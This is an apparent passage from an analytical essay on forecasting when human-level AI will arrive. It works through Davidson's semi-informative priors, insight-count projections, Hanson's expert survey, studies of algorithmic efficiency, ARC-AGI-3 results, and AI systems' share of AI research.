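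### Whether the human rates still apply

At the rate in Bergal's study, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 conjectures in a year. OpenAI's model produced claimed solutions to 372 problems in one evaluation, about 16 years' worth at that rate. The 156 or so solutions with Lean proofs alone amount to more than six years' worth.

The comparison exaggerates the speedup if the 4,000 problems were easier than the conjectures on Wikipedia, and many of them surely were. Some may never have had much human attention. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions, because they were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. A first attempt also solves the problems that are easy for an AI system, so a second attempt by the same model should solve a smaller share of what is left, though a better model might solve at least as large a share.

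The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain away, because mathematicians had worked on it since 1859 and few expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for a proof with AI's help. It also describes a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If that draft is correct, someone reached a proof without AI at about the same time, so AI did little to bring the date forward.

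It is also unclear whether the AI-assisted proof contains a great insight. Tao had said in March that the hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Alpöge's proof may contain one, but it is so long that nobody can tell yet, and he says he doesn't understand all of it himself. He describes steering the early work and then falling behind: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). An enormous amount of routine reasoning may have replaced the new idea that people had expected to need. For a forecaster, that would mean some problems that seem to need insight can be solved by routine reasoning once enough of it becomes practical.

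The Yang-Mills proof seems closer to that description. It extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematician at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On this account, the delay came from a shortage of skilled labour rather than a missing idea. The other half of the problem is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no similar starting point for that half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

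Erdős problems have an exact statement to prove, and Lean makes the answer easy to check. A search for a missing idea in AI would lack both advantages, and testing a new learning method requires experiments that take time and computing power. Erdős problems were also unusually well suited to AI, since most are in areas of mathematics where language models do well. However, Understanding AI notes that improving AI models involves a good deal of mathematical optimisation, which resembles what these systems have become good at.

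The human base rates are probably too low for a search in which AI systems do much of the work, but the mathematical results don't show by how much. With a 117-year half-life, doubling the pace of the search raises the chance of success within ten years from 6% to 11%, and a tenfold speedup raises it to 45%. Anyone forecasting from the history of conjectures now has to estimate that speedup, and the estimate affects the forecast far more than any bias on Bergal's list.

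## Estimating the chance from decades of failed attempts

Nobody has built human-level AI, so forecasters can't calculate how often attempts to build it succeed. They do have a record of failed attempts going back to the Dartmouth workshop. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) made a forecast from little more than that record.

He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received one message a year, saying how much research and computing had gone into AI and that AGI still did not exist. He then asked how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a stricter standard than human-level AI. He chose 2036 to compare his estimate with Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI by that year.

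### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first. Under these assumptions, the chance of another sunrise after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

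For AI, the record contains only failures. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is:

P(success next year) = 1/(n + 2)

Davidson counted 64 failed years from 1956 to the end of 2020, which gives a 1/66, or 1.5%, chance of AGI in 2021. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Most of the terms cancel, leaving 65/81, or 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%.

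The same rule looks less reasonable when applied to 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Even the organisers of that year's Dartmouth workshop hoped only for a significant advance.

The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long one attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99%, and if each lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

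Davidson argued that the 64 years of failure up to 2020 correct only part of the early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. But people had another reason for doubt before AI research began, because they already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

### A lower starting point

Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance of success that a forecaster would have given the first year of trying. He also let the forecaster choose how many virtual successes to assume, which controls how strongly later failures change the estimate, and the date from which to count failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes, and n years have failed, then:

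P(success next year) = 1/(N + n/v)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen 300 attempts, one of which succeeded. Counting from 1956 adds 64 real failures, which brings the total to 364 attempts, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, or 0.27%. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next k years is k/(N + n + k − 1), where N is the number of virtual attempts (300) and n is the number of real failures (64). For the 16 years to 2036, this is 16/379, or about 4%.

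The table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities and for a forecast made at the end of 2026, after 70 years of failed attempts and with ten years left before the deadline.

| First-trial probability | Next year, after 64 failures | By 2036, after 64 failures | Next year, after 70 failures | By 2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% | 1/72 | 12% |
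| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

The estimated chance of human-level AI by 2036 is lower in 2026 than it was in 2020, mainly because fewer years remain. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance within the next 16 years is 8.6% when calculated from 2026, compared with 8.9% from 2020.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success in this model by less than a fifth, because someone who thought success would probably take centuries shouldn't be surprised by 64 years without it. The wait until the odds of success reach even was 299 years at the start and 363 years by the end of 2020, having grown by one year for each year of failure.

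The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster is of the starting estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success. With ten virtual successes, the yearly chance falls only to 1/110. With one it falls to 1/200, and with 0.1 it falls to 1/1100. A drop that large makes sense only for someone who thought from the start that AGI would be either easy or extremely hard. Davidson found values between 0.5 and 1 the most reasonable. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%, so the choice makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low.

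### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability has far more effect, and Davidson estimated it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | Assumption | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least a 3% chance of success within 100 years | Above 1/3000 | Most |
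| | 25% within 100 years (conservative) | About 1/300 | |
| | 50% within 50 years (optimistic) | About 1/50 | |
| Technologies with a transformative effect on work and society | Two so far in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | A half-life of 117 years | About 1/170 | Least |

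Davidson listed 11 successful projects in the class he trusted most, and they took a median of 75 years to complete. His conservative estimate of 1/300 is partly meant to allow for the fields that failed, though nobody knows how large that allowance should be.

Applying the same reasoning to the technologies under development in 2020 tests whether it proves too much. If it gave every ambitious scientific project a good chance of success, it would predict far more transformative inventions than anyone expects.

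Davidson's best data were on mathematical conjectures, but he doubted that proving one is much like developing AGI. He combined the classes by judgement rather than by formula and settled on 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thought a reasonable person could differ from his individual figures by a factor of three or more.

Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. They also proposed measuring the time from when a technology was conceived to when it was realised, such as from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing for computers. Davidson didn't work out what these would imply. Using ancient ambitions would presumably have lowered his estimate, since people pursued most of them for thousands of years without success.

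### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

So far, a calendar year when a few dozen people worked on AI counts the same as one when many thousands did. As an alternative, Davidson treated each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as one attempt.

He used percentages because the work required is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. If every researcher-year counted equally and the field kept growing exponentially, nearly all of the probability would fall within a period of about 20 years, which is far more precise than his knowledge justified. He also drew on a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology A depends on total research effort R:

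A = kR^m

Here k and m are positive constants, so each 1% increase in effort raises the level of technology by the same percentage. If each such rise has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so does each 1% increase in effort.

To set the new first-trial probability, Davidson assumed that his calendar-year estimates suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year. A field growing that fast goes through about 2.5 times as many 1% increases each year, so the 64 failed years count as about 159 years of 4.3% growth, and the next 16 count as about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then 40/498, or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure. The chance rises by less than 2.5 times because faster growth also increases the number of past failures.

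The result rises further if an attempt is defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert between computation and research, Davidson relied on the image-recognition study that Cotra also used. Over the seven years it covered, better algorithms saved between five and six doublings of computation while total researcher-years roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

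Computation had grown so much by 2020 that, even at this rate, the past counts as roughly 190 ordinary years. If the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, the 16 years to 2036 add about 36 more, which gives a 7% chance of human-level AI by then. If it costs $100 billion, they add about 70, which gives 13%. Davidson averaged these chances with higher figures based on the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, and arrived at 15%.

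The $100 million case assumed that the largest training run would use about 2,200 times as much computation in 2036 as in 2020. If that computation grew 3.55-fold a year from 2020 to 2026, the rate Demski cited, it had already increased about 2,000-fold by 2026. Most of the attempts that this case spread over 16 years would then have happened in the first six, without producing AGI.

### Combining the versions

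For his central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, Davidson gave starting weights of 30% each to the versions based on calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for the failures up to 2020. If one version had given a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another 25%, the first version's weight relative to the second should double.

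His low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignores computation, and starts with a 20% probability that human-level AI is impossible. His high estimate of 18% uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, gives most weight to counting failures only from 2000, and assumes a $100 billion training run by 2036. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible changes the result only modestly when the first-trial probability is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a 20% starting weight on impossibility grows to 23% by 2020, and the calendar-year chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the same 20% grows to 67%. Davidson found such a large change implausible and took it as another reason to prefer a low first-trial probability.

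He also considered the possibility that AGI requires several separate achievements. In his calculation, this slightly raises the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The chance rises because he kept the probability of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25%. Needing several achievements makes early success very unlikely, so more of that 25% falls in later decades. Steps that must come in sequence have a similar but stronger effect.

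This result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. The person in isolation has heard only that AGI doesn't exist, so perhaps just one is missing. Someone who knows that two separate achievements are missing should be much more pessimistic. Even if Laplace's generous rule applies to each, the chance of getting both between 2020 and 2036 is 20% of 20%, or 4%, and the chance of getting three is 0.8%. Within Hassabis's estimate of "one or two" breakthroughs, the chance could therefore be five times higher if one is needed rather than two, at least if solving one doesn't help with the other.

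### Objections to the model

Davidson's result depends heavily on the first-trial probability, which nobody can measure. Changing it from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year figure from 1.5% to 8.9%, and he admitted that his choices were highly subjective. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes the reference classes, together with the upward adjustments for research and computation, as the most important part of the framework. A defender of the model can reply that every forecast contains subjective judgements, and that here a critic can change them and see the effect.

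That reply is weaker if the judgements are hard to find. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions and conclusions at the start, with papers whose readers have to search for key assumptions. Davidson's summary lists the main inputs, but readers have to read much further to learn, for instance, that the computation figure depends partly on that single study of image recognition.

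Over a wide range of inputs, the model supports the conclusion that decades of failure can rule out great confidence that AGI is near but can't show that it is far away. With calendar years as trials, one virtual success and a 1956 start, no first-trial probability gives much more than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. An estimate well below 5% has to come mostly from a belief, held before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. There may be good grounds for that belief, but the failures since 1956 add little to them.

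Another objection is that the chance of success differs between attempts. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, yet the basic model gives the first year the highest chance. Davidson replied that the versions with several achievements remove this flaw and, after a few decades, agree with the basic model to within a factor of two. This reply addresses the early years better than the present. If AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, the chance of success could rise each year, while in the calendar-year version it can only fall. A forecaster could count the systems' work as extra researcher-years, but would need to know how much human work it replaces.

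A forecaster can also move the start date. Davidson considered 2000, when about $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as the brain has by a common estimate, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is 4.8% for a start in 2000 and 2.3% for a start in 1650. It falls to 0.2% for a start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work.

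But early years should count for less than modern ones, so Davidson weighted them by population, economic growth or technological progress. He found that the years before 1956 were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With this weighting, the result for a 5000 BC start rises to about 3%. Choosing a later start date makes more difference when the first-trial probability is high and research is growing quickly. In Davidson's high case for researcher-years, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 15% to 25%, because it removes most of the failures.

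The most serious objection is that the model leaves out what AI systems can do. A year of great progress and a year of none have the same effect on the estimate if both end without AGI. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that could be adjusted for other evidence. He accepted that the near-term figures were too high as a result, since the systems of 2020 were plainly not about to become AGI. He suggested correcting for this by assuming five more years of failure, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

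The model may also fail to distinguish between easier and harder goals. A forecaster in 1956 could have applied it to grandmaster-level chess or to superintelligence. The reference classes might differ somewhat, but judgements about what counts as "ambitious" are too vague to separate a goal from a slightly harder one.

### How much weight it should keep

Davidson said the framework is of little use when it leaves out reliable, informative evidence. For example, nobody would use it to forecast the release of the next iPhone if Apple had already announced the date. He thought it most useful for a project whose difficulty is deeply uncertain and whose progress nobody can measure.

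AI fitted that description better in 2021 than it does now. The five extra years of failure that he assumed have since passed, so his central model now gives an estimate closer to 4.6% than to the better-known 8%. The person in isolation would not know that, in the same period, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had expected to wait decades for and taken over much of the work of programming.

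The 4.6% can still serve as a starting point, equivalent to odds of about 1 to 21. If a forecaster judges that the recent evidence is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 10 to 21, or a chance of about a third. The odds would be even if the evidence were 21 times as likely. Growth in research and computation shouldn't count as evidence here, because the model already includes it.

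How much weight the model deserves also depends on whether AGI needs an idea that nobody has had. If present methods are enough, forecasters can measure how fast systems are improving, and the record of failure since 1956 adds almost nothing. If an idea is missing, better scores on present tasks may be little help in predicting when someone will have it, and a forecaster is closer to the position of the person in isolation. Even then, 1956 may be the wrong start date, because researchers could hardly have looked for a solution to the shortcomings of language models before language models existed.

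## What AI's own research history shows about insights

Davidson's model records only that each year of AI research ended without human-level AI, and leaves out what researchers found in those years. To use that history, the Median Group, a small research organisation, counted the insights behind current AI and projected the count forward, while Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfields had come.

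### Projecting a count of insights

The Median Group compiled its list of insights in 2018, with a date for each. *More Insight Timelines*, a forum post that calls for similar lists in other fields, notes that the list goes back to Han dynasty China. The group was interested in advances that let machines do more without using more resources, so a bigger computer doesn't count.

Epoch AI explains the projection in a review of forecasting models. The Median Group considered discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network design from the 1990s that can retain information over long sequences. It fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945, which gives a constant number per year. The user guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people already have, and the model calculates when they will have the rest.

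An invented example shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose researchers have found 150 insights and find 2.5 more each year. If the 150 are 75% of the total, 50 are left, which will take 20 years. If they are only 50% of the total, 150 are left, which will take 60 years. At 90% the wait is under seven years, and at 25% it is 180. If researchers have found n insights, find r more each year, and already have a fraction f of the total, then:

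years left = (n/r) × (1 − f)/f

The list provides n and r, but the user has to get f from somewhere else. Disagreement about what counts as one insight doesn't always change the forecast. Splitting every insight in two, for example, doubles both n and r, so the answer stays the same. Uneven counting does change it. If 30 of the 150 insights are ancient results in mathematics and a forecaster drops them, a guess of 50% for f implies 48 years instead of 60.

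A user who doesn't want to name a fraction can choose a Pareto distribution, which spreads the probability over many possible totals. The chance that the total is more than k times the number already found is then 1/k^a, where the exponent a is another input. If T is n/r, or 60 years in the example, the chance of having every insight within t years is:

P(all found within t years) = 1 − (T/(T + t))^a

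With an exponent of 1, there is a 50% chance that more than half of the insights are still missing, and the median wait is 60 years. With an exponent of 0.2, that chance rises to 87% and the median wait to 1,860 years.

Epoch AI's figures for the Median Group's model look like the second case. They give an 8% chance of human-level or transformative AI by 2050, a 15% chance by 2100, and a median later than 3000, though Epoch interpolated some of these figures. Counting from 2022, the invented example with an exponent of 0.2 gives 7% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The late median comes mainly from the assumption that the total number of insights could be enormous. If researchers found insights twice as fast, the median wait in the example would still be 930 years.

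This formula has the same form as Davidson's, with the exponent in place of the number of virtual successes. If insights arrive at a constant rate, counting them is equivalent to counting years. The list therefore adds something to Davidson's approach only if the user has good reason to believe that people have found a particular fraction of the insights.

The assumption that insights arrive at a constant rate is also doubtful. Epoch notes that it may be too optimistic, if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic, if growing investment speeds up discovery. It can also take years to see which ideas matter, so a list made in 2018 probably missed some from the years just before. The transformer, which dates from 2017, shows how much a single late entry can matter. When Epoch's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3%, Davidson's 28%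 and Cotra's 50%.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

Hanson estimates AI progress by asking how far the field has come, rather than by counting insights. He worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and returned to a conference on probability in AI in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in 20 years the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked the same question of experts he met at talks and workshops.

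AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates the answers from 14 named people and the conference veterans. The last column below extrapolates each answer at the same pace.

| Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |
| Computer-assisted training, robotic grasping | 1% or less | 1,980 or more |
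| Analogical reasoning, early vision, robotics, big data | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation, constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language processing | 10% or 20%, depending on the expert | 180 or 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |

The typical answer of 5% to 10% implies another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps a great many centuries.

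The calculation is very sensitive to acceleration. If a field covered 5% of the distance in the past 20 years and its pace doubles every 20 years, it needs about 68 more years, rather than the 380 it would need at a constant pace. AI Impacts' summary says that only one respondent saw any acceleration, but its table lists four, three of whom answered in 2015 or 2016. Those three told Hanson that the acceleration had begun only in the last two to five years, when deep learning was spreading. Two other respondents saw a slowdown.

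Extrapolating also requires a rule for combining subfields. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Requiring every subfield to reach human level would give a much later date. But a single advance can speed up progress in many subfields at once, as language models have done for translation, question answering and programming. Averaging the past progress of separate subfields does little to predict such advances.

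Hanson asked about subfields as people defined them 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can draw the boundaries around whatever succeeded. The precaution is sensible, but the percentages have no agreed scale. Natural language processing shows how unreliable they are. In 2013, Claire Cardie estimated that the field had come 20% of the way to human-level performance in 20 years, a rate that implies reaching it around 2093. Ten years later, GPT-4 was holding conversations and summarising documents. Either the field sped up enormously or it was already much closer than her estimate suggested. In both cases, asking experts how far they had come did not reveal this.

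### What made language models more efficient

Researchers have measured progress in language models more precisely than in most of Hanson's subfields. They usually ask how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one, so a method that needs a tenth as much has a tenfold efficiency gain.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three published estimates of the yearly gain, which imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months. But Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found a much wider spread of estimates, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year including error bars. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

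A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to explain by new ideas alone. Ho compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At that rate, the newer methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look very different. Most of the gain must come from something other than a steady supply of new algorithms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources of the gains from 2012 to 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold in total. The researchers trained small models, removed or replaced one innovation at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so all the changes together produced a 7.9-fold improvement over an LSTM,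 rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The picture changed when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, while most other innovations gave about the same gain at every size. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on any earlier word, and the computer can process a whole training passage at once. In the experiments the advantage rose from eightfold to 29-fold as the performance target became harder. Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget for a notable model, which was smaller than the budgets of the best models, gives these results:

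| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other innovations counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The log scale is appropriate because the gains multiply. The second change corrected a mistake in the rules OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text. They had relied partly on small experiments. DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla showed that the amount of training text should grow at the same rate as the model's size.

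On this account, one large idea explains most of the measured progress over 11 years. This supports forecasters who expect a missing insight, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures. But the transformer became so valuable only because companies kept increasing the computation they used. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency kept rising after 2017 even without new ideas, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with scale.

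A smooth curve of algorithmic progress is therefore no evidence that insights arrive at a steady rate. Nor can it be used to estimate the chance of another insight in a given year, because one architectural change in 11 years is statistically compatible with an average of one every two years or one every four centuries.

The largest numbers are uncertain because the models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the 352-fold figure comes from extending the curves across several orders of magnitude of computation. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change that figure a lot. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, perhaps because the experiments didn't test improvements in data.

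### Better data and bigger budgets

Better data may have contributed more than all the small changes to model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models combining published designs with public collections of training text, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design cut it 3.7-fold. Making both changes cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. This is less than the 44-fold from multiplying the two gains, so they partly overlapped.

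Most of the work on data consisted of collecting more web pages and filtering them better, which is closer to routine work than to insight. A team can try a filter, train a model on the result, and see whether the model improves. All the designs were transformers, however, so the experiment compared data work only with the smaller ideas that came later and couldn't measure the contribution of the transformer itself. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that better designs helped mainly by letting companies train larger models without the training breaking down.

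In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge reached a similar view from his experience in the field. He could name few truly algorithmic improvements that had a massive effect in the previous three years or so. The main ones were reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an extra training stage between the first and last, and both depend heavily on good data.

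Spending explains much of the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that computation for the top models in its data had risen nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the gains from methods shared across the industry or from any company's private methods. Those methods mattered much more for small models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, add that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required models that cost more to run.

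These studies compare the contributions of ideas and money, but they don't show whether money could have replaced the ideas. By the extrapolation above, an LSTM trained on the typical 2023 budget would have needed about 352 times as much computation as an early transformer with the same performance. If computation grew fivefold a year, LSTMs would have reached that performance less than four years later, provided that someone could pay for the larger runs and that LSTMs kept improving at that scale. The delay would be longer for the largest models, because the transformer's advantage grows with computation. Chips or money might then have run out before LSTMs caught up, which would have made the transformer necessary in practice even if it was unnecessary in principle.

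### Why both sides claim the same breakthroughs

The other main example is reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They came from the second change Demski counted, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in computation.

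Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning recently achieved what training on more text alone had not, which supports people who expect a missing insight. But reinforcement learning is decades old, so people who expect incremental work to be enough can see the advance as a combination of known ingredients. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, using less computation for training, so the idea can't have been very hard to reproduce once people knew it worked. Reproducing an idea is much easier than having it first, however, so DeepSeek's speed shows little about how long the original search took.

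Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If he is right, researchers could have had the idea years earlier and dropped it after a failed test. The hazard rate for this kind of insight depends on computing power as well as on the number of people working on the problem. It could rise suddenly when models pass some size, even if researchers are no more inventive than before.

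Even the number of recent breakthroughs is unclear. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes in the dominant approach between October 2018 and July 2026, or about one every two years, the rate Demski used. It lists training a model separately for each task, then prompting large general models with a few examples, then training on instructions and human feedback, and finally reasoning models and agents. That makes three changes, unless agents count separately from reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues found one dominant change in a longer period because they measured only the efficiency of the first stage of training. That measure doesn't capture the effect of human feedback, which made chatbots far more useful.

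### Testing the gap with unfamiliar games

Efficiency studies can't show whether language models lack some abilities altogether. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that they lack some. It lists six problems, including generalization, continual learning and learning from few examples, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this claim. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The best AI model at release scored 0.5%, which seemed to support the view that something basic was missing.

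The scores then rose quickly. In July, ARC Prize measured a roughly fourfold jump, to 30%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it can remember. On a second harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, the model scored 99.9%. The 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with earlier models.

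One interpretation is that the benchmark measured a gap that ordinary development could close. Six months is a short time to find, develop and release a fundamental insight, so the simplest explanation for the improvement is more training of known kinds. Anyone who took the March score as proof of a missing idea was wrong, or at least underestimated how quickly it could be found.

Sceptics can reply that developers had six months to prepare. The games used for the official scores are not public, so a model can't memorise them, but a company can train it on thousands of similar games. The score would then show how well the model learned a type of game from a great deal of practice, while the claim was about how little practice people need. The March score came from models finished before the release, so it may better measure how models handle something unfamiliar.

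The difference between the harnesses also has two interpretations. If software around the model can add 37 percentage points, poor memory was a large part of the problem, as Hassabis has said. Engineers may have solved that problem without a new learning principle, or they may have worked around it in a way that suits short games but wouldn't let a system learn a job over several months. OpenAI also hasn't explained everything that changed inside the model, so outsiders can't rule out that its researchers had a new idea.

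Both accounts of the preparation would predict a score of 0.5% followed by 62.7%. A strong new model's first-day score on the next unfamiliar kind of test would distinguish them better. If that score is high, models have become better at learning in general, but if it is close to zero again, developers have closed one more specific gap and not the gap in general learning that matters to the sceptics. Even then, the speed of the rise counts against forecasts that human-level AI is far off, because if companies can close each specific gap within a year of measuring it, they may be able to reach human-level AI one gap at a time.

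### AI systems as researchers

Humans have done most AI research so far. In 2026 the leading companies began to report how much of their research AI systems do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

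OpenAI and Anthropic both measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention. The share of work AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. Doing 26% of the work instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast.

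In an outside test of the part of research that matters most for finding a missing insight, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please about their own questions. Still, the result is compatible with the companies' figures, because most of the work in AI research is programming and running experiments, and an agent can do a large share of that without being good at judging which idea is worth pursuing.

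Better software could let a company run more or better automated researchers on the same chips, which could then improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. Economists model these returns with a number r, where each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, efficiency grows faster than total effort, so each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each round takes longer than the last.

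Ho reports that existing estimates of r fall both above and below 1. He thinks they are based on too slow a rate of software progress, threefold a year instead of about tenfold, and that correcting this raises r. He thinks they also count gains from training larger models as the work of researchers, and that correcting this lowers r. He leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosive loop, but gives about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold within a year. Forecasts are sensitive to such judgements. The median date for the full automation of programming in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved by roughly three to five years, mostly because of a change in how the model represents automated research.

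Economic history suggests that more research labour does produce progress, but that it takes more and more labour to sustain the same rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Automated researchers could supply such increases cheaply. But chip researchers were improving a known technology, and the increase in their numbers only kept its growth steady. Extra labour might help more or less than that in a search for one unknown idea.

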